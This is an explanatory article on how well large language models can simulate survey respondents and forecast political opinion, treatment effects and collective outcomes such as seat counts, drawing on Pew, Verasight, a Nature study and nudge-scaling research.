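# From predicting survey responses to predicting collective political outcomes

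## Predicting answers and predicting outcomes

Large language models are computer programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and use them to produce new text. Since the early 2020s, social scientists and polling firms have tried using them to predict political opinion and behavior. One way is to have the model answer as a survey respondent. The researcher describes a person (age, state, income, past votes), gives the model a survey question and records the answer. Repeating this with many descriptions produces a simulated sample, also called a silicon sample. Another way is to ask the model directly for the probability of an event, such as a party winning an election.

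Both methods have had successes, but simulating individuals, forecasting what will happen and forecasting what an intervention would change are different abilities, and a model can have one without the others. For example, a model that predicts what people say about rent control may be unable to predict what would happen if a government introduced it.

### Four targets

An invented state has three districts of equal size, each electing one member of the legislature. Two parties compete, and one, the Tenants' Party, promises to cap rents. A forecaster could want to predict at least four different things in this state.

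The smallest prediction target is one person's answer, such as whether a particular 45-year-old nurse who rents her apartment would tell a pollster that she plans to vote for the Tenants' Party. Researchers working at this level often build digital twins, which are simulated respondents each based on one real person's profile. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes the US polling organization's elaborate version. Each twin got its human counterpart's demographics and voting history, 71 other items from an earlier survey, and a short model-written commentary on the profile. It then took the survey one question at a time, with its earlier answers still visible. Since the real person had taken the same survey, the researchers could compare their answers directly.

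The opinion marginal is the share of a population giving each answer to one survey question. If 52% of voters in the state name the Tenants' Party and 48% name its rival, a simulated sample can reproduce those shares while getting many individuals wrong, as long as the mistakes in each direction balance. It can even match the marginal on every question in a survey and still contain people unlike any real respondent. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, built such a population on purpose by drawing each answer independently at random from the human marginals. In their main tests, all six language models covered the range of real respondents less well than these random mixtures did. This could matter a good deal for the Tenants' Party, because a correct marginal for each question would not show whether the people who like the rent cap mostly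 stay home on election day.

A treatment effect is the average difference an intervention makes to an outcome. If the party sends a leaflet to a random half of voters, and support is 55% among them and 52% among the rest, the leaflet's effect is 3 points. A model could predict this effect correctly while overestimating support in both groups by 6 points, or predict the 52% correctly and badly overestimate the effect. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) found that, across countries, the errors in simulated answers and the errors in simulated effects had a correlation of only 0.10. Models can also forecast effects without simulating people. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the written plans of studies, mostly randomized trials, and asked for the effects directly.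 The newest model's forecasts missed by a median of 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome.

The last target is a collective outcome, a result that many people or an institution produce together, such as which party controls the legislature, whether the rent cap becomes law, or whether landlords organize and get it repealed. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) describes a chain from individual agents, through their interaction under shared rules, to collective phenomena. A survey skips the interaction, because each respondent answers alone and the pollster adds up the answers.

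Accuracy about collective outcomes does not guarantee accuracy about individuals either. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), a Llama 4 model reproduced the overall course of cooperation in games played on a network, but not the variety in how individual humans decide.

### From votes to seats

A correct marginal doesn't determine who wins the legislature. Suppose the model predicts exactly the 52% of the vote that the Tenants' Party has. If the party's support is 70% in the city district and 43% in each of the other two, which averages to 52%, it wins the city by 40 points, loses both other districts by 14, and goes into opposition despite having a majority of the votes. If its support is 54%, 54% and 48%, it wins two seats and controls the legislature. If its support is 52% in every district, it wins all three seats.

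Average treatment effects have the same problem. A leaflet that adds 3 points in every district moves the party to 73, 46 and 46, and no seat changes hands. A leaflet that adds 9 points in one losing district and nothing elsewhere has the same average effect, but it raises the party from 43 to 52 in that district and gives it control. If an experiment reported only the average, readers could not tell the two leaflets apart.

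Real elections show the gap between votes and seats on a larger scale. Democrats took about 56% of the vote for the US House of Representatives in November 2026 and were on course for 260 of its 435 seats, or about 60%, according to NPR's *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (2026). Predicting the seat count from the vote share requires knowing where the votes were cast and where the district lines ran.

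Simulated samples are often weakest on this sort of detail. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, a report from the polling firm Verasight, measured an average error of 6.6 points for the population as a whole, but 11.7 for Republicans and 13.8 for Democrats. The model pulled each party's supporters toward an even split, and the opposite errors partly canceled in the total. In a deliberately extreme example, a simulator that flattened the three districts in this way might return 55%, 50.5% and 50.5%. Its statewide figure of 52% would still be correct, but it would forecast three seats instead of one.

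### When errors cancel

Researchers who use simulated samples hope that individual mistakes will cancel out in the average. Whether this happens depends on how independent the mistakes are of one another.

Let each voter rate their chance of voting for the Tenants' Party from 0 to 100, and let a simulated voter's rating miss the real one by an error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of *s* points. Let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two simulated voters. The sum of *n* such errors has variance *ns*² + *n*(*n*−1)*rs*², with one term for the errors taken singly and one for all the pairs. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the error in the mean:

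*s*²[(1−*r*)/*n* + *r*]

The square root of this is the typical size of the error. With *s* = 30 points and *n* = 1,000, independent errors (*r* = 0) give a typical error of about 0.95 points, which is very small given how inaccurate the individual predictions are. With *r* = 0.01, the typical error is about 3.1 points. A correlation of 0.01 is too small to notice by looking at pairs of respondents, yet it makes the thousand simulated voters equivalent to only about 91 independent ones. Adding voters shrinks the part divided by *n* but not the *r* that stands alone, so a million simulated voters would still have a typical error of about 3 points.

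Each error can be split into a personal part of about 29.8 points and a shared part of 3 points that is the same for everyone. Averaging removes only the personal part. Shared errors arise easily when one model simulates every respondent, because any information about recent events that the model lacks is missing from all the simulated respondents.

Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and 'timely and topical' questions* (2026) gives a clear example. In January 2026, approval of President Trump was 46% among 6,700 digital twins and 37% among real adults. In April it was still 46% among nearly 5,000 twins but had dropped to 34% among real adults. Chance would typically move an average of 5,000 independent answers by less than a point. Most of the gap came from Republicans, whose approval the twins overstated by as much as 19 points. Morris and colleagues tried a larger sample, but going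 from 500 simulated people to 5,000 only reduced the average error from 6.8 points to 6.7. If the errors had been independent, the average error should have fallen by about two thirds.

Polls of real people share errors too. Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues compared 4,221 late polls with the results of 608 state-level US elections in *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*. The typical error was 3.5 points, about twice what most published margins of error imply, and polls of the same election shared an error averaging about 2 points. They attribute this to pollsters struggling to reach the same groups and using similar rules to guess who will vote. A reader's comment on *Survey Statistics* (2026), a blog post about that work, reports a later study of US Senate polls in which errors became smaller over time but also more uniform, and averaging polls does not remove uniform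 errors.

The 2026 midterms fit. Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026) covers 27 races for governor and US Senate, and polls understated the Democratic margin in all but one of them, by about 4 points on average over the full set. (A 4-point error in the gap between two parties is roughly a 2-point error in each party's share.)

Shared error does less harm to comparisons. If a simulator overstates support for the Tenants' Party by 6 points in both the city and the countryside, the difference between the two is still correct. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) examined six language models on 60 survey questions in 12 countries and found that 58% of the variance in their errors was common to all six. About two thirds of this common part was also constant across countries, so it canceled when two countries were compared. The gain was modest, with an average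 error of 19.9 points for a single country's figure and 16.6 points for a difference between two countries. Errors also cancel only if they are the same on both sides. If a model overestimates how much leaflets persuade voters, that error affects only its predictions for voters who got one, so subtracting the prediction for the other voters doesn't remove it.

### Measures of accuracy

Three measures recur in this literature, and they can rank the same predictions differently.

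Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If five leaflets have true effects of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points and a model predicts 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, the correlation is 1, although every prediction is double the true effect. Mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, regardless of direction, and is 3 points for these leaflets. The doubling doesn't matter if a party only wants to pick its best leaflet, but a party at 43% in a district that relies on a predicted gain of 8 points would expect to win with 51% and reach only 47%.

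The usual measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (coded 0 or 1), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives the Tenants' Party an 80% chance of winning scores 0.04 if it wins and 0.64 if it loses. Forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* describes a rescaled version, the Brier Index, on which forecasting 50% every time scores 50% and perfect foresight scores 100%. ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with human forecasters, has used the index since March 2026. The rescaling does not change the rankings.

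A Brier score has to be compared with a baseline, and the right one is often the base rate, which is how often a given kind of event occurs in a comparable set of cases. If coups happen in 2% of country-years, a forecaster who always predicts a 2% chance will score about 0.02, which looks excellent but requires no insight into any particular country.

By mid-2026, several of the best AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ordinary forecasting questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people selected for their outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. This result is about predicting what will happen, and it leaves open how well the same systems can predict what would happen if somebody acted differently.

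### Forecasting a response to an intervention

Suppose half the races the Tenants' Party enters look promising and half look bad. In promising races it wins 80% of the time without late advertising and 85% with it. In bad races the figures are 20% and 25%. Late advertising therefore adds 5 percentage points to the chance of winning in both kinds of race. But the party is short of money and advertises only in races that look bad.

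An observer who sees only the advertising and the results will learn that the party wins 25% of the races in which it advertises and 80% of those in which it does not. A conditional forecast is the probability of an outcome given that some event is observed to happen, so the observer's conditional forecast for a race with advertising is a 25% chance of a win. This forecast is correct, and over many races its Brier score would be as good as the observer's information allows. But it would be a very bad basis for advice on whether to advertise, because it seems to show that advertising loses elections.

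The party's treasurer needs a causal forecast, which is the probability of an outcome if someone intervened to bring about an event and left everything before it unchanged. For a race picked at random, that probability is 55% with advertising and 50% without.

*From Forecasting to World Modeling* (2026) found this split in tests of forecasting models on demand and prices. More data improved the forecasts, but it improved the estimated effect of a price change only where prices had not been responding to demand. Adding some information made the forecasts more accurate but the estimated effects less accurate. Epidemic modeling has the same problem, and *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (2026) traces it to the assumptions that models must make, often implicitly, about how a new policy would change people's behavior.

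Judging an intervention after the fact requires a counterfactual, which is what would have happened under a different choice. Before the 2026 midterms, Republicans redrew congressional districts in several states. Rakich (2026), in *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*, concludes that the new maps won them more seats than they would otherwise have had, helping in Texas and Florida but possibly backfiring in North Carolina. This conclusion compares the recorded seat count with an estimate, because nobody held the 2026 election on the old maps.

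Four obstacles make causal forecasts of collective outcomes harder than the advertising example suggests:

- **Strategic interaction** is a situation in which each actor's best choice depends on what the others do or are expected to do, as when a third party's supporters switch to the Tenants' Party because they think their own candidate cannot win.
- **Reflexivity** is the property of a forecast that changes the outcome it describes once people learn of it; *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads officials to impose the measures that bring cases down.
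- **Rare events** such as revolutions and coups leave few cases to learn from and few on which to score a forecast.
- **Counterfactuals have no ground truth**, since a country either adopts a policy or does not, whereas the simulated world of *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) can run both ways.

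## Comparisons with human surveys and survey experiments

Researchers usually test a simulated sample by comparing its answers with those from a survey of real people. The human answers show what share of the simulated sample should have chosen each response. Survey experiments show a message to a random subset of respondents before they answer, so researchers can also test whether the simulated sample reproduces the treatment effect.

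### Building a simulated respondent

The researcher draws a simulated sample from a list of people, usually a census file or a large survey, so that its mix of ages, incomes and past votes matches the population. For each person, the model returns either one answer or a probability for each answer option. The researcher then weights and adds up the results as in an ordinary poll.

The list matters because language models learn largely from internet text, and the people who write online are not a cross-section of voters. If *b* stands for a type of person, the share of the population giving some answer is

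P(answer) = Σ P(answer | *b*) × P(*b*)

with the sum running over all types. The census supplies P(*b*), so the model only has to supply P(answer | *b*). Suppose 40% of voters in the invented state rent their homes, and the model gives renters a 70% chance of backing the Tenants' Party and homeowners a 40% chance. The estimate is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 52%. A perfect census file does nothing to correct a model that is wrong about how renters vote.

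A digital twin simulates one real person instead of a type. Pew Research Center built its twins from members of its American Trends Panel, a standing group of randomly selected US adults, and the profiles included details such as county, union membership and religious attendance. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, acting as a social-science expert, wrote the commentary on each profile, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 answered the new survey. Each twin got the questions and answer options in the same order as its human counterpart, and in Spanish if the person had taken the survey in Spanish.

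In their latest test, Morris and colleagues drew 1,000 adults from census records, which contain no political opinions. They used statistical models fitted to about 15,000 Verasight interviews to fill in each adult's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and news habits, so the resulting simulated people did not correspond to real individuals. GPT-5.4 then estimated the probability of every answer.

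Researchers can also ask a model directly for the percentages instead of simulating individuals. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, tried both methods with GPT-4o-mini on 84 policy questions from a 2022 survey of about 60,000 Americans. Across 1,680 combinations of question and demographic group, the direct request came closer to the human distribution 77% of the time. The simulated individuals were far too alike. The survey results came out before the model's training data ended, so some of the advantage could be recall of published percentages. Still, Pew acknowledges that direct estimates are generally more accurate, and it chose twins because they show where a model goes wrong. Pew's error rates therefore describe simulated respondents, and an AI system might estimate the overall percentages better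 by another method.

### Early results

Argyle and colleagues introduced silicon sampling in 2023. They gave GPT-3, a model from 2020, the backstories of real respondents to American national election surveys, and found that its answers followed much the same patterns across groups as the respondents' answers. In one test, GPT-3 wrote lists of four words describing each party's supporters. Human judges guessed that people had written 61.2% of these lists, compared with 61.7% of the lists that people had written.

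Bisbee and colleagues reported serious problems a year later. They had ChatGPT play 7,530 respondents from the same survey series and rate social and political groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The average ratings were close to the human ones, but individual ratings varied too little. Of the estimates of how ratings varied with traits such as age, race and party, 48% differed significantly from those in the human data, and 32% of those had the opposite sign. The same prompts also gave different results in April and July 2023, because OpenAI had updated the model in between.

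The narrow spread of simulated responses can lead researchers to recruit too few people. The number of respondents a study needs is proportional to the square of the ratio of the standard deviation to the effect. For a question about whether hostility between the parties had grown since 2012, the human data had a standard deviation of 31.4 points and an effect of 7.8, which gives a squared ratio of about 16. The simulated data had a standard deviation of 16.1 and an effect of 12.5, which gives about 1.7. A researcher who planned the study from the simulated data would have recruited roughly a tenth of the people needed.

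### Pew's test of 2026

Both of those studies used models that are now very old. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) reports a harder test with a much stronger model, richer profiles and many questions about current events. Across nearly 300 questions, the twins' answers differed from the human results by an average of 12 points, and the average error was over 15 points on about 28% of them.

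The questions came from three survey waves. The January wave, with 6,700 twins, asked about the Trump administration, immigration officers, Greenland, Venezuela and data centers. The March wave, with 3,398, covered world affairs and included factual questions about the US Constitution. The April wave, with 4,981, covered presidential approval, national problems, military action in Iran and sleep habits. Average errors from Pew Research Center, in percentage points, were as follows:

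| Group | January | March | April | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 11.3 | 14.7 | 11.2 | 12.4 |
| Republicans and leaners | 15.1 | 16.6 | 16.4 | 16.1 |
| Democrats and leaners | 12.2 | 16.7 | 11.9 | 13.6 |
| Black adults | 14.1 | 18.5 | 12.7 | 15.1 |
| Hispanic adults | 12.7 | 16.8 | 12.3 | 13.9 |
| Asian adults | 12.5 | 16.1 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| White adults | 11.7 | 14.1 | 11.6 | 12.5 |
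| High school or less | 12.3 | 16.1 | 12.5 | 13.6 |
| College graduates | 11.1 | 14.2 | 10.4 | 11.9 |

Age and sex made little difference. The twins of people who rarely or never use the internet did especially badly, as one would expect of a model trained on online text.

Some of the errors look like stereotypes. Among Hispanic adults, 42% of the real people said they were at least somewhat likely to follow the soccer World Cup, compared with 97% of their twins. Among everyone else, 25% of the real people and 22% of their twins said so. The real gap between the two groups was 17 points and the simulated gap was 75. Political questions produced similar exaggerations. Asked whether billionaires' fortunes are good or bad for the country, 45% of real Democrats said bad, but 86% of their twins did. Averaged over the three possible answers, the error was about 27 points for Democrats and under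 4 for Republicans. On Israel, the simulation was wrong about Republicans, with 95% of their twins holding a favorable view but only 58% of the real people.

Morris and colleagues had the opposite problem. Their predictions put each party's supporters too close to an even split. The way the model answers probably explains part of the difference. Suppose a model gives each of 100 Democrats a 60% chance of disliking billionaires. If it has to pick one answer per person, it may pick the more likely one every time, which makes the group unanimous. If it reports probabilities, the group average is 60%, even if the true figure is 90%. A correction designed for one method would make the other method's predictions worse.

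Pew's twins were also too uniform as a population. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) reports that, on trade with China, 98% of twins but 42% of adults said that China benefits more. The twins clustered both on answers that described change and on answers that described none, with 88% saying that India was getting stronger (against 30% of adults) and 92% saying that Iran's influence was staying the same (against 33%). On rating scales, they often avoided the extreme answers. When the survey asked how well "keeps his promises" describes President Trump, 40% of adults but only 3% of twins said not at all well. This is a serious problem for predicting collective outcomes, because the people with the strongest feelings are often the ones who vote or protest.

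The twins' answers were also inaccurate on recent developments. Face coverings for immigration officers were acceptable to 38% of adults but only 17% of twins. A quarter of adults had heard a lot about data centers, compared with 3% of twins. The direction of the error was hard to predict. The twins somewhat overstated worry about the cost of healthcare and consumer goods but greatly understated worry about the price of electricity. Pew Research Center found such errors mostly, but not only, in questions about circumstances that arose after the model's training data ended.

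Changing the model changes which questions it gets wrong. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) lists the January questions on which GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.6 came within 5 points of the human result, and the two models succeeded on different ones. The list includes presidential approval and face coverings, both of which Claude missed by a wide margin, so GPT-5.1 must have come close on them. That doesn't help a pollster much, because without the human survey there was no way to know which model to trust on which question.

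### Verasight's tests and the problem of party

Verasight's results are more encouraging on a few questions. In their latest test, Morris and colleagues came within 2.1 points on Trump approval and 1.8 on which party's candidate people would support for Congress. A fresh poll of 1,000 people would miss by about as much. But the error was 12.8 points for awareness of US action in Venezuela, 11.0 for a question on the federal budget and 10.1 for willingness to vote for a third-party candidate. They say this is because party, ideology and past vote account for over 95% of the variation in approval and congressional vote, but much less of the variation in answers to other questions.

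This can't be the whole explanation, since Pew's twins also had party, ideology and past vote in their profiles and still overstated Trump's approval by 9 and then 12 points. The rest of the explanation may be that Republicans were turning against a president most of them had voted for. Verasight's agents had a better chance of reflecting that change because their attitudes, including views of personal finances, came from interviews over the previous year, and the same interviews supplied the benchmark.

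Simulations did worse in Verasight's earlier tests. In the first, the simulation recorded about 20% of the real people who disapproved of Trump as approving of him, and it put the wrong side ahead on a question about zoning rules. A later test of 52 mostly nonpolitical questions had an average error of 14.5 points. Adding information did not reliably help. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* upgraded the simulation to GPT-5 and added turnout records and an extra attitude question, but the simulation still missed opinion on immigration by 11.3 points.

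Both organizations have a stake in human polling. Verasight sells it, and *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* (Deane, 2026) describes Pew's commitment to having real people answer its surveys. But academic groups with no panel to sell find many of the same faults. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) tested 18 models and found that they relied heavily on a person's party and did much worse for unusual combinations such as Black Republicans. Putting the same facts in a different order could shift the national result by 10 points or more.

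The reliance on party distorts the correlations between opinions, even where each marginal is right. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) measures how strongly people's answers on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, are correlated. These correlations were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strong in the simulations as among humans. GPT-6.1-Sol, the newest model in the test, was the most extreme, and a simulated person's party explained 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers as a real person's did. Forcing every marginal to match the human survey did not fix this. In a public simulated this way, the Tenants' Party would find almost nobody who votes for its rival but likes the rent cap, and those are the voters it would hope to win over.

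### Predicting particular people

A test of predicting individuals' answers is harder to pass by luck than a test of predicting overall percentages. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a test on individuals using a telephone survey of 1,206 people in Taiwan, conducted after the January 2024 elections. They gave three language models five demographic facts about a respondent, that person's answers to 28 questions, and the whole population's percentages on 14 other questions. The models then had to predict the person's answers to those 14.

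Always guessing the most common answer was right 46.6% of the time. The best language model, Qwen3.5, reached 52.1%. A random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees, reached 58.3% after training on the answers of about 960 other respondents. Qwen3.5 closed a little under half of the gap between the baseline and the random forest, which is respectable because it was given no individual answers to the target questions. But it beat the baseline by only 5.5 points, and a regression using only demographic facts barely beat it at all.

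The models' scores varied by topic. They averaged 67% on which party would best improve welfare, an answer that follows closely from party loyalty, and 23% on a scale from 0 (independence) to 10 (unification with China), which measures the main division in Taiwanese politics. Ku and colleagues think the scale is hard to predict, but this explanation seems incomplete because the random forest got 56% on it from the same background answers. Evasiveness from safety training could be part of the problem, but removing that training raised one model's score on the question and lowered another's.

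Ku and colleagues also qualify the older criticism that language models' answers vary too little. The answers of their two best language models had about 85% of the spread of human answers, compared with 72% for the random forest. Any method that predicts people's answers from limited information tends to place them too close to the average, so the problem is not unique to language models.

Other individual tests look better or worse depending on the measure used. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes a study that built digital twins of over 1,000 people from interview transcripts and reported 85% relative accuracy on the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey. Relative accuracy is the twins' accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers and the twins matched 68%, the score would be 85%.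 By contrast, Peng and colleagues (2025) found an average correlation of 0.20 between twins and their humans across 164 outcomes, according to *synthetic respondents*, an online table of such studies.

A September 2026 study in *Scientific Reports* shows why every comparison should include the score from always guessing the most common answer. The study tested how well 27 models could predict 1,511 Serbian adults' reactions to simulated social media posts. Revista Bula's *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes* reports that the models were right 70.7% of the time, while always choosing the most common reaction would have scored about 79.3%. In a second test, which only asked whether people would like or dislike a post, the best models showed some predictive skill, reaching 0.29 on a measure where 0 means no predictive ability and 1 means perfect prediction.

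### Predicting survey experiments

Simulation has its strongest results in predicting treatment effects. In July 2026 *Nature* published a study by Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues that covered 70 nationally representative US survey experiments, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. All the experiments were preregistered, which limits selective reporting. The researchers gave GPT-4 a description of a fictional participant, including age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and ideology, along with the text shown in one experimental condition, and had it predict that participant's answer. They then averaged the predicted answers within each condition and took the difference between conditions as the predicted effect.

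GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlations stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted before its training data ended, and open-weight models also did well. GPT-4 could therefore make useful predictions about experiments whose results it had not read.

However, the predicted effects were too large. The economist Steve Bickley, writing about the study, puts them at around twice the real ones. As the doubled leaflet predictions showed, this kind of error does not affect correlation. If each true effect is *x* and each prediction is 2*x*, the covariance and the product of the standard deviations are both 2Var(*x*), so the correlation is 1. But each prediction misses by |2*x* − *x*| = |*x*|, so the average error is the same as if every prediction had been zero.

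Halving the predictions would fully correct this example, but real predictions are less tidy. The factor of two also comes from comparing forecasts with finished human experiments, so a researcher working on a new kind of question wouldn't know whether it still applied. Human forecasters overestimate effects too, according to *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?*, an article in the German newspaper taz.

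The earlier paper *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024) also found effect sizes that were too large. It reran 156 psychology and management experiments on three models and reproduced 73–81% of the main effects, but only 46–63% of the interactions. Interactions are effects that depend on something else, as when a leaflet persuades renters but puts off homeowners. A party especially needs to know about them when deciding where to send its leaflets.

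Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues also assembled a second archive of 15 megastudies with 606 effects. A megastudy tests many interventions, such as different messages encouraging vaccination, against the same outcome. GPT-4's correlations were lower here, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. One plausible reason is that the interventions in a megastudy share a goal and specialists designed many of them, so they tend to differ little. Some of these studies also took place in the field, where people had to act rather than only answer a question.

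A model can be least accurate about effects for one group and least accurate about marginals for another. Bickley notes that GPT-4 predicted effects slightly better for white and Republican samples, but the errors on marginals in Pew's table were largest for Republicans. This is consistent with Li and Ji, who found a near-zero correlation between the two kinds of error.

### Uses short of replacing the survey

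Defenders of simulation mostly propose more modest uses than replacing polls, and the best supported is screening messages. If the Tenants' Party has 40 possible leaflets and can afford to test only 5 on real voters, it only needs a rough ranking. The *Nature* study supports this use for survey responses, and combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. Screening can also be abused. The study tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to lower people's intention to get vaccinated, and Bickley warns that a model that refuses to write such posts could still help someone choose the most effective one.

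Another proposed use of simulation is the pilot study, a small trial run before an expensive experiment. Simulation can reveal a confusing question or an unpromising intervention, but it is riskier for deciding how many people to recruit. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a team that expects an effect of 4 points when the true effect is 2 will recruit a quarter of the people it needs and may well conclude that a working message does nothing.

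Defenders also expect better-informed twins to remove some of the faults, but the results so far are mixed. The interview-based twins did well, but in the Serbian study richer profiles hardly helped, and Verasight's extra information sometimes made its results worse. Bang and colleagues had more success by giving each simulated person a level of political engagement, a set of values and some issues on which to depart from the party line, with more of these issues for people who pay less attention to politics. Instructions to be diverse had only made the answers more random, so that the same simulated person often gave different answers when asked twice. The new personas were both varied and consistent. With open models, they had the lowest error in how opinions fit together at a human level of consistency, although the error was still larger than between two samples of real people. GPT-6.1-Sol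 improved only partly.

Fine-tuning, or training a model further on examples of the task, is probably the most promising of these repairs. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. On studies not used in training, their best model's predictions matched the distribution of human answers 36% better than before fine-tuning. Morris and colleagues object that tuning a model for new events would require new surveys about those events, which defeats the purpose. This objection is strong for polls on breaking news but weaker for experiments, because people's responses to a type of argument may change slowly.

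Simulated answers can also stretch a human sample without replacing it. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, study several ways to do this. In a simple version, a model predicts answers for a very large sample, and interviews with a smaller one measure the model's error:

estimate = average prediction in the large sample + average of (real answer − prediction) in the interviews

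The second term removes the model's average error, however large. The gain in precision depends on ρ, the correlation between predicted and real answers across individuals. If the large sample is big enough and the researcher scales the predictions well, the variance is 1 − ρ² times what the interviews alone would give. A thousand interviews would then be as precise as about 1,042 with Peng and colleagues' correlation of 0.20, or 1,333 with a correlation of 0.5. This approach is safe, but with current twins it may save very little money.

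The sociologist Josef Brüderl, quoted by taz, fears that if people skip the interviews, a degenerative process will follow in which findings from simulated data feed into the next generation of simulated data. If nobody had interviewed real Republicans in April 2026, for example, the twins' steady 46% approval for Trump in Pew's results might have been accepted as a fact about public opinion.

### What survey designs leave out

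A twin that matched its human counterpart on every question would only reproduce a survey, in which everyone answers alone. In the invented state, the nurse who tells a pollster that she supports the rent cap doesn't hear what her colleagues think or know whether enough of them will vote to make voting worthwhile for her. Survey comparisons therefore don't test how people's choices depend on one another, although studies in which language models play games with one another do include this dependence.

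Her answer has no consequences either. Saying yes to a pollster takes little effort and carries little risk, whereas voting takes time and she could lose her apartment by joining a rent strike. Neither her survey answer nor a model's prediction of it shows what she does when the notice arrives.

An opponent's reaction can reverse the ranking of two messages, even if a model predicted their survey effects correctly. Suppose one leaflet moves support by 3 points in a survey experiment and another moves it by 2, and a model predicts both effects exactly. The Tenants' Party sends the first. Its rival finds an error in the leaflet's figures and responds with a mailing that wins back 2 of the 3 points, leaving a gain of 1. The second leaflet would have kept its full 2-point effect, because it made a claim that the rival could not easily answer.

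## Field trials and what happens when a policy reaches everyone

A field trial tests an intervention on people going about their ordinary lives and records what they do. In a typical trial, researchers mail a leaflet to a random half of the voters on a list and later check the official record of who voted. If the intervention works, someone usually proposes giving it to everybody. Its effect in the trial can differ from its effect in a survey, and can change again when everybody receives it.

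### From an answer to an act

Suppose a survey experiment shows every respondent a leaflet on screen and finds that it raises the share of renters who say they will vote by 6 percentage points. When the Tenants' Party mails the leaflet out, half the recipients throw it away unopened, which cuts the effect to 3 points. If only half of the newly willing voters then vote, turnout rises by 1.5 points. Using a model's accurate prediction of the survey result to forecast turnout would therefore overestimate the effect by a factor of four.

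The people can change too, since renters who agree to take surveys may follow politics more closely than renters in general. The setting can also change, because work, rain and other parties' leaflets also influence voters on election day. Delivery often changes when a trial becomes a full policy, for example when an agency replaces a few committed volunteers with a contractor or a form letter. Once an intervention reaches many people, those who get it may affect those who don't.

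### Nudges in journals and in government

Research on nudges gives some idea of how large these changes can be. A nudge is a small change in how a choice is presented, such as a reminder or a simpler form, that leaves people free to choose and hardly alters what the options cost. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained the results of all the trials run by two of the largest nudge units in the United States, government teams that apply behavioral science. They compared 126 trials, covering 23 million people, with nudge trials in academic journals. In the journals, the average nudge raised the share of people doing the desired thing by 8.7 percentage points, a 33.4% increase over the control group. In the government units, it raised the share by 1.4 points, or 8.0%.

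Selective publication accounts for about 70% of the difference. Researchers are more likely to write up statistically significant results, and journals are more likely to publish them. This exaggerates effects most when studies are small. The working-paper version of DellaVigna and Linos (2020) reports that the median nudge in the journals went to 484 people, compared with 10,006 in the government units. A journal study of that size had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 6.3 points, which implies a standard error of about 2.25 points. An estimate therefore had to exceed about 4.4 points to count as significant. If a nudge's true effect was 1.4 points, a journal-sized study could get a significant positive result only by overstating the effect at least threefold. The same calculation for the government units gives a threshold of about 0.6 points.

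Most of the remaining difference comes from the nudges themselves. The academic studies used more face-to-face contact, while the government units relied more on letters and emails. The units' staff also reported tighter institutional constraints, which kept them further from their preferred designs.

Experts who had not seen the results of the government trials overestimated the effects, with a median forecast of 4 points. People who worked on nudges professionally were much closer, with a median of 1.95 points. DellaVigna and Linos suggest that the other forecasters relied too much on published studies. A language model that learned about nudges from journal articles could easily make the same mistake, which may be one reason GPT-4 overestimated effects in the *Nature* study.

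*Scaling Nudges* (2025) also describes smaller effects at scale than researchers had anticipated, and examines the roles of people's existing motivation and substitution. Substitution could mislead a party that sends reminders to vote by mail. If 3% of recipients switch from voting in person to voting by mail, a trial that counts only mail ballots will show a gain of 3 points, even though turnout hasn't changed.

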